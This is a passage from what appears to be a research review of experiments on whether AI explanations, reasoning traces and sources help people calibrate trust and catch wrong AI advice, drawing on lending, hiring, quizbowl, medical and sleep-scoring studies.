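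In the groups with charts or written descriptions, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. This probably exaggerates how little people read. The researchers later decided they had hidden the instruction too well, and it appeared with the easiest student, for whom the AI's prediction matched everyone's first answer.

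In 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation before making their final decision. They took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Final answers given in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took more than 20 seconds, presumably because people spent longer on harder cases.

The cost-benefit account of checking would predict this, because an explanation seems less useful to someone who has already reached the same conclusion. But if the loan officer and the AI misjudge an applicant in the same way, their agreement gives her little reason to read the explanation, so she may miss a fact in it that would change her mind.

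Formats that took longer to read also changed more minds. Participants shown highlighting took 1.9 times as long as those shown no explanation, while those shown charts took 3.2 times as long and those shown written descriptions 4.0 times as long. When the AI disagreed with participants, written descriptions multiplied the odds that they would switch by 6.5 among people with no experience of AI and by about 1.8 among people with experience.

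Those switches were often mistakes. Inexperienced people with written descriptions switched in 77% of the disagreements in which the AI was right, but also in 73% of those in which it was wrong. The same descriptions worked better for experienced people, who switched in 51% of disagreements when the AI was right and 37% when it was wrong. But with bar charts, experienced people switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong (59%) than when it was right (53%). These subgroups were small, and the researchers did not test the differences statistically.

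The comparison between formats is also uneven because the researchers collected the data on charts and written descriptions in a second round, with a different model behind the advice and a different method of calculating the explanations. Some of the extra switching may come from those changes rather than the format.

### Warnings about a model's limits

Telling people in advance where a model fails might make them read its explanations more critically. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 418 UK adults each judged 15 predictions about skin lesions. Everyone saw a melanoma score, a reliability score that showed how familiar the picture was to the model, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. The five groups differed only in their introduction. One group saw no example predictions, and three others saw confident examples, unconfident ones or both. The fifth group saw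 both and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction for the same lesion.

The examples alone had no reliable effect on trust. People who learned about the model's limits rated individual predictions differently from people who saw no examples, but the two groups' scores on a general trust questionnaire did not differ after the analysis controlled for factors such as general willingness to trust AI. The warning's effect on calibration was also inconsistent. The researchers compared trust in individual predictions with six measures of the model's performance, and the two groups differed significantly on only three.

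The researchers conclude that experience with the system mattered more than the introduction. The set of 15 predictions that people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how far their trust was from the model's performance, while the introduction added only about 3%. Some of this gap may arise because the model was more accurate on some sets than on others, so the distance between trust and performance would have varied even if everyone had given identical ratings. The gap was much smaller for the trust ratings themselves, where the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction added 5.4%.

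People's trust also did not become better calibrated as they worked through the cases. They did not find out which predictions were right, so they had little information to help them improve.

### Comparing the effects

The table separates the three outcomes. "No clear change" means that any difference could easily be due to chance.

| What people saw | Reported trust | Reliance | Telling right advice from wrong |
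|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, incomes (Zhang and colleagues) | Not measured | No clear change | No clear change |
| Feature importance, job applicants (Hunsicker and colleagues) | No clear change | Closer to wrong scores | Worse |
| Feature importance, car prices (Matschak and colleagues) | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Feature importance, students (Spillner and colleagues, 2026) | Depended on the workflow | No clear change | No clear change in over-reliance |
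| Feature importance as charts or text, students (Spillner and colleagues, 2025) | Not reported | More switching, mainly by people new to AI | Little sign of improvement |
| Point counterfactuals, house prices (Röber and colleagues) | Not measured | No clear change | Not measured |
| Interval counterfactuals, house prices (Röber and colleagues) | Not measured | More decisions left to the model | Not measured |
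| Confidence scores, incomes (Zhang and colleagues) | Not measured | More switching when confidence was high | Better calibrated, but no more accurate |

None of these explanations clearly helped people tell right advice from wrong. Confidence scores, which show how likely a prediction is to be right but don't explain it, gave the best result for calibration. In a second experiment, with 100 people and harder puzzles, Cohen and colleagues showed some participants the probability the AI assigned to each possible answer. These participants corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, the highest rate of any group. But the differences between groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.055), and neither the probabilities nor a heat map of the important parts of the puzzle made people significantly more accurate than the AI's answer alone did.

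A model can give a wrong answer a high confidence score, and the score can't show the loan officer that the system has misread a figure. Explanations can in principle show this, so their failure to help in the hiring experiment is more discouraging than a failure in a task where people had nothing to check.

### Paid volunteers, low stakes and artificial errors

Most participants in these experiments worked online for small payments, and a wrong decision cost them little or nothing. Zhang and colleagues paid five cents for a right answer and deducted two for a wrong one, while Spillner and colleagues paid a flat £3 and asked people to imagine that students' futures were at stake. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that over-reliance fell when right answers paid more, so people may accept bad advice less often at work than they did in these experiments.

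Indifference can't easily explain everything, though. Spillner and colleagues point out that people who didn't care could have kept their first answers without considering the AI's, yet those who answered first accepted more wrong advice. Also, 40% of participants in the hiring experiment had experience selecting job applicants, and the main results did not depend on this.

The errors are harder to generalise from. The hiring algorithm's mistakes were all large and in the same direction, and the simulated student AI's errors were chosen at random. Real errors have causes, such as a gap in the training data, and experiments with invented errors can't show how often a real model's explanations would reveal its mistakes.

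The AI was also wrong far more often than most organisations would accept, in about a quarter of the student cases and half of the car prices. People may check more carefully when they meet errors this often, and the error rate also affects whether explanations seem to help. If the small differences in the car experiment were real, then with the AI right about 6 cars in 12, each person would make about 0.2 fewer correct decisions with explanations, because explanations add 0.29 harmful switches and only 0.08 helpful ones. If the AI were right about 11 times in 12 and people reacted to each kind of case in the same way, explanations would add about 0.05 harmful switches and 0.14 helpful ones, making people slightly more accurate. Explanations would still make them more likely to accept the AI's advice in the one case where it was wrong.

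## Experiments with reasons written by language models

Methods such as SHAP calculate an explanation from the model whose prediction they explain. A language model can instead write a paragraph in favour of any answer, right or wrong. For an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why the correct answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct, then why the incorrect answer was correct. It wrote a paragraph for both. When people read these paragraphs without any sources, they rated the justification 5.52 out of 7 on average for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

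Readers can easily mistake a language model's written reasons for an account of how the model reached its answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people answers to exam problems from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long "reasoning trace" before it answers. Some people also saw the trace, while others saw a defence of the answer that a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. In 83% of cases, people said the defence helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the trace, even though V3 had played no part in producing the answers.

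The trace also may not be faithful. Palod and colleagues cite earlier research in which a trace's correctness was only loosely related to the correctness of the answer. Many users don't see the trace, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show a summary instead.

### Agreement with right and wrong answers

In August 2024, Kim and colleagues gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. A fictional AI called Theta answered every question and was right half the time. Its answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to three web pages, or with both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta and how accurate this made them. The last column assumes that people would react the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time.

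| What came with the answer | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | Accuracy, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is probably because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

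Explanations raised people's agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by about 5. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question, but only 28% did when it added an explanation.

Whether explanations or sources lead to better decisions depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people reacted the same way regardless of the AI's accuracy, they would decide more accurately with sources alone than with explanations alone when the AI was right less than about 75% of the time. Above that, they would do better with explanations, although they would still accept 83% of the AI's wrong answers.

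A *Nature Medicine* study of skin lesions found a similar pattern among people without medical training. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), written explanations improved their accuracy by 13.4% when the AI's diagnosis was right, more than the diagnosis alone did. When the diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with explanations and by 14.6% without them. The explanations often drew plausible conclusions from ambiguous details in the pictures, and a layperson would have little chance of checking those conclusions.

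### More persuasive wording

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more forceful explanations win people over more than neutral ones. Each of the 320 participants judged 20 cases, predicting either whether someone in US census data earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a class. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. Others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. After each case, all participants learned whether their own answer was right.

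The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately, but neither prediction held. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. The increase was smaller and not quite significant with mildly persuasive explanations, and smaller still with extreme ones. The extreme explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put readers off. People also took longer to decide after reading the extreme explanations.

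Explanations led people to follow the AI more, but this did not improve their accuracy. People who saw only the prediction followed right predictions noticeably more often than wrong ones. Exploratory analysis suggests accuracy did not improve because, in some comparisons, explanations raised agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as agreement with right ones.

An ordinary explanation may therefore be persuasive enough to cause over-reliance, even when the model is asked to write neutrally. GPT-4o is now an old model, but Marusich and colleagues ran the same prompts on newer ones and saw no differences in the text that made them expect substantially different results.

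### Knowledge that only the person has

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning makes people neglect information that only they have. For example, the loan officer might know that the applicant's employer is about to close. If the AI doesn't know this, even a sound argument from it would leave out something important.

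The researchers asked 752 people to act as hiring managers and paid them 7.5 cents for each correct decision. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions, then judged 40 candidates, committing to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. For the first 20 candidates, both the participant and the AI had the candidate's ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, the participant also saw a rating for personality fit, which carried the most weight in the formula that determined the correct decision. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating.

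While waiting for the recommendation, one group saw a message that the AI was thinking. The other two groups watched its reasoning appear word by word. One saw a brief version with one line of argument, and the other saw an extensive version with three.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with AI, same information | Agreement with AI, private information | Gain in accuracy from private information |
|---|---|---|---|
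| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Among participants with private information, those who saw reasoning agreed with the AI about four percentage points more often than those who did not. The information also improved their accuracy significantly less. Chen and colleagues had calibrated the task so that people with the personality rating would be more accurate than the AI, so the extra agreement was likely to reduce accuracy. The longer and shorter versions of the reasoning did not differ significantly in their effect on agreement, so shortening the text would not have solved the problem.

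The researchers measured agreement with the AI, so what the paper calls trust is reliance. The crowding-out was also partial, since people who saw reasoning still got more than four-fifths of the benefit that the other group got from the private information. Some of the gap may be because seeing the reasoning made people slightly more accurate on the first 20 candidates, which left less room for improvement, but that can't explain why they agreed with the AI more often on the last 20.

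A loan officer might do worse than the participants, who saw their private information as a number beside the other ratings and were reminded that the AI lacked it. She would have to remember the rumour about the employer, recognise that it mattered and work out for herself that the AI didn't have it. But she might do better if she were more confident in her own knowledge than the participants, who had just learned a made-up hiring rule.

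### Rationales for rejecting a proposal

Often a decision has no right answer to look up, so it is harder to tell whether a written argument is sound. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on such decisions at MIT Solve, a platform that funds projects with a social purpose. In 2024, 228 people screened 48 real proposals on global health equity to decide which should advance to the next round. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on the same experiment, describes 72 of these people as experts affiliated with MIT Solve and the rest as community screeners.

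The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions. In one, screeners worked alone. In another, GPT-4 recommended passing or failing the proposal and named any criteria the proposal failed. In the third, GPT-4 also gave a written rationale. Screeners were nine percentage points more likely to reject a proposal with either kind of AI help than without it.

Rationales made no significant difference for objective criteria, which concern measurable facts. For subjective criteria, which screeners were less able to check, they followed GPT-4's recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale, and the experts were just as susceptible.

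This extra compliance did not lead to better decisions. In the conference paper, both groups with AI help outperformed people working alone, but those given rationales did no better than those given bare recommendations. A newer version, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), reports that bare recommendations improved decisions, whereas recommendations with rationales did not. Screeners who read rationales rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced and were less likely to overrule GPT-4 when it was wrong.

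The panel's judgement is an imperfect standard, since nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded. If the panel undervalued an unusual idea, a screener's decision to reject it would count as a good one. But the rationales took the screeners time to read, and there was no evidence in either version that they improved decisions, even by the panel's standard.

Some screeners may have used the text to question the recommendation. In the working paper's mouse-tracking data, screeners who clicked more on recommendations to fail a proposal on objective grounds were more likely to overrule them, especially when the recommendation came with a rationale. Closer reading may have exposed weak arguments, but people who already disagreed may also have clicked more to find support for their decision.

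### Arguments on both sides

Most explanations, like those in Spillner and colleagues' student experiment, defend only the AI's answer. Palod and colleagues tested whether showing arguments for and against the answer would help. They gave 125 people who had finished high school eight difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems each from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an argument but could rarely solve the problems. DeepSeek R1 supplied the answers, half of which were right, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

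Five groups of 25 people saw different material. The last column gives what Palod and colleagues call false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers (over-reliance) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
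| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Showing people arguments for and against an answer led to the least false trust and reduced over-reliance by about seven points compared with showing the answer alone. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, though, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The result is promising but needs testing in a larger experiment.

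The figures give less support to the paper's criticism of reasoning traces. False trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, although Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments increased it. People who saw the full trace accepted wrong answers almost as often as that group, and accepted right answers far more often. They judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as people who saw arguments for and against. Only the one-sided argument raised over-reliance, and it raised acceptance of right answers by more.

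Displayed reasoning did better here than in the hiring experiment, and the tasks may explain the difference. A reader who knows some physics can follow and question the steps in a trace that works through a physics problem. In the hiring experiment, the reasoning could be sensible and still mislead people, because the most important fact was missing.

### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources had a clearer benefit. In the Theta experiment, when answers came without an explanation, links raised agreement with right answers by about six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten. An earlier study by Kim and colleagues shows how sources can help. In it, 16 people thought aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. One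 participant initially accepted its answer, then checked the sources, noticed the mistake and answered correctly.

In the larger experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who had clicked were right 37.0% of the time, those who had links but ignored them 24.2%, and those without links 19.5%. Clicking was voluntary, so part of its apparent benefit may come from the kind of person who checks sources. The links were also unusually good, because the researchers had confirmed that the pages existed, were relevant and tended to be accurate. Links to missing or irrelevant pages would protect people less from Theta's errors, and people who never open them might still take them as a sign of credibility.

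People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7% of the time) than when it was consistent (83.3%). In one example, Theta wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then put the populations at 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. The contradictions arose naturally and in explanations for only three questions, so other features of those questions may account for some of the difference.

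The remaining nine wrong answers had consistent explanations. A reader who looked only for contradictions would miss these errors and could become more confident in the wrong answers. As language models improve at writing consistent text, contradictions may become a less useful warning, even if some answers are still wrong.

Designers can also tell people directly what is wrong with an answer. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), 21 online workers compared pairs of AI-written responses, one deliberately made better than the other. The workers chose which they trusted more, then chose again after seeing accurate notes on each response's sources, the support for its claims, or the aspects of the topic it had missed. They chose the better response in 84 of 300 comparisons before seeing the notes and in 165 afterwards.

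This is a large improvement, but the notes nearly gave away the answer. For example, one said that a response had "no traceable origin". The same people also judged each pair twice, so they may have guessed that the notes were meant to change their minds. The experiment shows that people respond to honest warnings about quality, but not how a system could produce such warnings when it hasn't detected that its response is poor.

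### Evidence that experts can check

People who know a subject well may be able to check a written reason against their own knowledge. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced players of quizbowl, a competitive trivia game, who formed teams with 16 AI agents and played 24 matches. In one part of the game, the human players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates with confidence scores and written explanations, and then gave a final answer. The researchers recorded 1,440 of these decisions.

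One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, and the players correctly said nitrogen. One AI had the right approach but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon, with 93% confidence. The other said nitrogen, with 87% confidence and a clear explanation. Anyone who knew the periodic table could follow both explanations and find the more confident AI's mistake, and the players kept their answer.

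Teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Choosing one of the two AIs' answers at random would have been right 59.4% of the time. Teams kept a correct first answer 98% of the time, so the AI rarely misled them. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped them abandon wrong answers 12% more often.

Explanations were probably not the main reason for the teams' success, though. One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted what players relied on when they revised an answer. Players relied on agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of these decisions, on their own knowledge in 35.0%, and on the explanations in only 4.4%. The teams also had several rounds to see which AIs tended to be right. The researchers did not vary the explanations at random, so those that cited clues may have come from better AIs or accompanied easier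 questions.

### Features that inform and features that persuade

Gor and colleagues also measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the answer was right and whether players chose to follow the explanation. Two of the best predictors of a right answer were whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% accuracy) and whether its reasoning was coherent (72%), both as assessed by a language model. The players' choices were easier to predict from more superficial features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations (70%) or resembled the question in meaning (66%) or wording (63%). Whether the explanation grounded its claims in evidence from the question was the only feature among the six best predictors of both outcomes.

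A quotation can look like evidence without supporting the answer. If the loan system quotes the applicant saying he has "a stable job" and concludes that he will repay, the quotation is accurate but proves little. If it cites two missed payments and their dates, the officer can find them in the file and decide how much they matter. She would still need to look for facts the system left out.

Coherence is harder to classify. It helped to predict right answers in the quizbowl matches, but Lane and colleagues found that screeners followed GPT-4 more when its rationales were persuasive and consistent across criteria, without making better decisions as a result. A muddled explanation may reveal that a model has misunderstood a trivia question, but a rationale about a proposal's originality can be consistent throughout and still be wrong, and the screener has no fact to compare it with.

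Clarity and practical detail can also mislead people. Workers in Łajewska and Balog's study sometimes preferred the poorer response because it was clearer, gave specific examples or offered more practical advice. Some dismissed sources altogether when they thought the question was a matter of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best.

Readers are also poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them. When people in Palod and colleagues' experiment found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. The AI was wrong in most of the cases where people found the trace unhelpful, and a confusing trace may have been a sign of an error, so these figures don't show that unhelpful traces are better. But a company that chose its explanations by users' helpfulness ratings would have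 picked the one-sided argument, which had the highest rating of the four and the highest rate of over-reliance.

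## Studies of professionals doing their own work

Professionals might use explanations better than online volunteers, because they know what a good reason in their field looks like. But expertise isn't always enough. The expert quiz players recognized an AI's faulty reasoning, while the experienced evaluators of innovation proposals followed GPT-4's rationales as readily as anyone else. Professionals also work under time pressure and answer for their mistakes. Most studies of them come from healthcare, and many are small.

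### Sleep recordings

In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), Kraft, Theissler and colleagues asked eight professional sleep scorers to mark arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that help doctors diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. The scorers first marked two recordings alone, then revised their marks using an AI's suggestions, with explanations for only one of the two. On two more recordings, they saw the suggestions from the start, again with explanations for only one. The explanations showed the AI's confidence at each moment and highlighted the parts of the signals, such as breathing or pulse, that most influenced each suggestion.

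On average, the scorers rated their trust in the unexplained AI at 7.3 out of 10 and in the explained AI at 8.8. The rating for the explained AI was slightly above their confidence in their own unaided scoring (8.4). They gave these ratings only once, after using both versions, when they could easily guess what the researchers were comparing.

Performance is harder to judge because experts disagree about what counts as an arousal. These eight agreed only a little more often than they would have by chance. The researchers therefore used two answer keys. One was the clinic's marks, from the dataset they had used to train the AI. The other was a consensus they built from the clinic's marks and the scorers' unaided ones. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of arousals a scorer finds with the share of the scorer's marks that are right.

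Help from the AI raised the scorers' average from 0.42 to 0.56 when judged against the clinic's marks, although the AI alone scored 0.70. They scored 0.57 with or without help when judged against the consensus. The AI led them to find more of the arousals (84% instead of 67%), but a smaller share of their marks was right (44% instead of 52%). The AI clearly moved the scorers towards the standard it had learned, but it is unclear whether this made them more accurate.

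Kraft and colleagues also report that explanations improved performance by 18% on average, and by 30% when the scorers used the AI to check their own work. These figures come from dividing each scorer's F1 score by the AI's score on the same recording. The table gives the F1 scores before that division, calculated using the clinic's marks.

| When suggestions appeared | Explanations | Scorers with AI | AI alone | Median time |
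|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the scorer's own attempt | No | 0.52 | 0.75 | 38 minutes |
| After the scorer's own attempt | Yes | 0.59 | 0.66 | 66 minutes |
| From the start | No | 0.58 | 0.74 | 18 minutes |
| From the start | Yes | 0.54 | 0.64 | 36 minutes |

Averaged over the two workflows, the scorers' own results were only about 3% better with explanations (0.565 against 0.55). Most of the 18% arises because the AI did worse on the recordings that came with explanations. Within each condition, every scorer worked on the same recording, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the recording. The researchers divided the scorers' results by the AI's score to correct for the difference in AI performance, since a weaker AI is less helpful. But scorers with skill of their own will fall less far behind a weaker AI with or without explanations.

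The evidence that explanations raised trust is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improved scoring. Explanations also roughly doubled the time people took on the task, partly because the study required them to engage with the explanations.

### A scorer who trusted too much

Kraft and colleagues describe one of the eight scorers as having misplaced trust in the AI. This scorer accepted nearly all of the AI's suggestions and said that it had marked 95% correctly. Judged against the consensus, the AI had found 96% of the arousals, but 65% of its marks were false alarms. With its help, the scorer found 75 of the 76 consensus arousals, up from 56, but false marks rose from 156 to 236. The scorer's F1 score stayed at 0.39, the lowest in the group.

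In a later session, which showed the AI's unexplained suggestions from the start, the same scorer looked only at the moments the AI had flagged and finished in five minutes. This scorer came closest of all eight to the clinic's total number of arousals, because the AI happened to do well on that recording. The shortcut would have failed on a recording where the AI missed many arousals. A loan officer who reviewed only the applications rated "high risk" would have the same problem, since she would never see the bad loans that the AI had rated as safe.

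### When explanations lower trust

In cybersecurity, by contrast, people who saw explanations reported less trust than those who did not. Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) found this in *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, a study of 139 people with knowledge of the field who worked with an AI on blocking malicious internet domains. The explanations did not make the task feel more demanding or improve performance.

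Participants' comments suggest this may be because they had their own criteria for judging a domain, and seeing where the AI drew the line made its decisions look more doubtful. But their performance didn't improve, as it should have if the explanations had helped them doubt the AI in the right cases.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, found a similar hint among ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, who estimated the age of a foetus from ultrasound images. They worked first alone, then with a model's estimates, then with explanations as well. The explanations compared parts of each image with parts of images from the model's training data. The model's estimates cut the clinicians' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further change could easily be due to chance.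 Practice could also have contributed, because the explanations always came last.

Agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1 out of 5 after the explanations, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Reliance hardly changed. The clinicians moved 65% of the way from their own first estimate to the model's without explanations and 71% with them. Nicolson and colleagues also counted how often the clinicians followed the model when its estimate was better than theirs and ignored it when it was worse. This share rose from 66% to 69%, which was also not a significant change.

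Individual responses varied widely around the averages. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% when explanations were added, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. People who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve, but Nicolson and colleagues cite an earlier study of prescribing in which doctors' ratings of explanations were unrelated to how much the explanations influenced them. Responses may also differ by profession. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026), physicians considered explanations more important after using them, whereas nurses' views did not change.

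Nicolson and colleagues suspect that trust fell where the explanations did not match how clinicians judge an image. This fits the theory that people compare an AI's reasons with their own. But the sleep scorers trusted the AI more, even though they noticed that it relied on different data from what they normally look at. One recalled that the AI had picked up periodic leg movements that the scorer had missed.

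The sleep explanations may have done better because they pointed the scorer to a place in the patient's own data, which is easier to check than a comparison with another foetus. Kraft and colleagues describe a supporting experiment with chest X-rays, in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the image than with comparisons to typical examples. The wider evidence is mixed, though. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies, concludes that highlighting often improves clinicians' opinions of a system but has a less clear effect on their decisions. In several of the studies, explanations based on examples were associated with improvements in both.

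### Describing a problem or saying how to fix it

Some explanations only identify a problem, while others also include what the user should do about it. For the loan officer, the first kind might read, "The applicant's income is unverified," and the second might add, "Ask for his last three payslips." *Describe or Direct?* (O'Callahan, Sitters and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds in staff rostering for medical imaging departments. The participants were 20 final-year students with plenty of clinical experience but no formal experience of rostering.

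The students had to repair rosters that scheduling software could not complete. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, either described the problem or suggested solutions, and each student worked with both kinds of explanation. The median trust score was 3.62 with suggested solutions and 3.36 with descriptions (p = 0.009). Students also asked for a new explanation less often when the system suggested solutions. They had fewer failed attempts and finished sooner on average, but those differences could be due to chance.

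A suggested solution does more of the user's work than a description, so the students may have been rating the help rather than the explanation. Every group in the study also received explanations, so it can't show that either kind raised trust compared with none.

The researchers did not check the model's output for accuracy, but students reported that one of its several suggestions was usually wrong. One student lost trust when the system made something up, but kept relying on it as before "because you have to trust it in order for the thing to work". Another began to trust it more after ignoring the exact suggestions and looking only at the areas of the roster they mentioned.

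### Reviews of studies with clinicians

Reviews give a more favourable picture of trust than the experiments by Roch and Nicolson. In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* (2024), Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues screened 778 articles and found only ten that measured how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust. The review by Ud Din and colleagues also covers later work, but only in medical imaging.

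| Review | Results on trust | Rose | Mixed | No effect or no conclusion | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbacke and colleagues (studies to March 2023) | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Ud Din and colleagues (studies to November 2025) | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

These counts give a survey of opinions the same weight as a controlled comparison. Some of the five studies counted as increases in the 2024 review did not compare trust with and without explanations. In one, 295 physicians in Taiwan were more inclined to trust an AI if they found its results more explainable, but this could also be because people who already like AI find it easier to understand. In another, 70% of the pathology professionals surveyed agreed that explanations had increased their trust.

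In a more direct test from the same review, however, 223 doctors saw X-rays with and without annotations as explanations, and the explanations had little or no effect on their trust. The annotations made doctors who were not radiologists more accurate but did not significantly help the radiologists. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or worse in all ten studies.

Six of the ten studies measured trust with questionnaires, two with interviews, and two with both. The questions varied widely, and one study used confidence in a diagnosis as a proxy for trust. All ten covered rational grounds for trust, such as whether the system seemed competent, but only two also covered emotional ones.

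Researchers have measured reliance far less often than trust. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 82 user studies, mostly with medically trained participants, and list 29 that measured trust and only two that measured reliance. A hospital could therefore learn a good deal from these studies about whether its doctors would say they trusted an explained system, but little about whether they would follow it when it was wrong.

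The available evidence on that point resembles the results with volunteers. In a study of chemotherapy prescribing that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations with explanations, but the explanations did not help them spot incorrect recommendations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, found ten that described over-reliance or related biases, in which clinicians sometimes accepted wrong advice. It also describes the opposite problem, in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an AI make mistakes, even though it was performing as well as expected.

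### Test cases and real decisions

Of the three conditions, these experiments test only expertise well. The sleep scorers worked on real patients' recordings, but no diagnosis depended on their marks. The sonographers judged images by eye, which they had not trained to do because clinicians normally take measurements. The employees in the students' task were imaginary, although some students hesitated to follow suggestions that seemed unfair to an employee.

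The counsellors at the European employment agency had something closer to real responsibility because they were assessing actual jobseekers. However, the study measured their confidence in their assessments, not their trust in the algorithm.

Time pressure could change the results considerably. In interviews that Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise, clinicians skipped explanations that delayed their decisions or seemed redundant. A sleep scorer with a queue of patients might also skip explanations that double the time needed to score a recording. The scorer would then gain little from them beyond the impression that the system can justify its decisions.

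Participants may also be unusually open to AI. Kraft and colleagues report that many sleep scorers declined to take part, mainly because they feared that AI would replace them or that they would be giving away their expertise. The clinicians in the ultrasound study rated their comfort with using such algorithms in practice at 4.3 out of 5 before the study and 3.5 after it. Average trust among volunteers like these may be higher than in the profession as a whole, although this is less of a problem when a study compares the same people with and without explanations.

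A study of eight or ten people can show that something happens, but not how often. One of the eight sleep scorers trusted the AI far too much. Even if the eight had been a random sample of the profession, the true share of scorers who do so could be anywhere from under 1% to about 53%. Small samples are common in this field. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, 21 had 16 participants or fewer.

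None of these experiments tracked the same professionals' trust over months of use. The sleep study took each person about five and a half hours. Trust rose as the students worked through their rosters, but they were all given the problems in the same order and were also getting used to the software.

Interviews suggest that the long-term effects could differ. Cardiovascular staff in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) valued explanations but said that trust grows through consistent performance, training and real cases. Clinicians in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of HIV care, expected to develop trust in a system gradually while comparing it with their own judgement. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), based on interviews in Australian critical care, distinguishes initial trust, based on whether a tool seems useful,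 from later trust, based on whether it has proved useful. Its interviewees thought explanations could support both.

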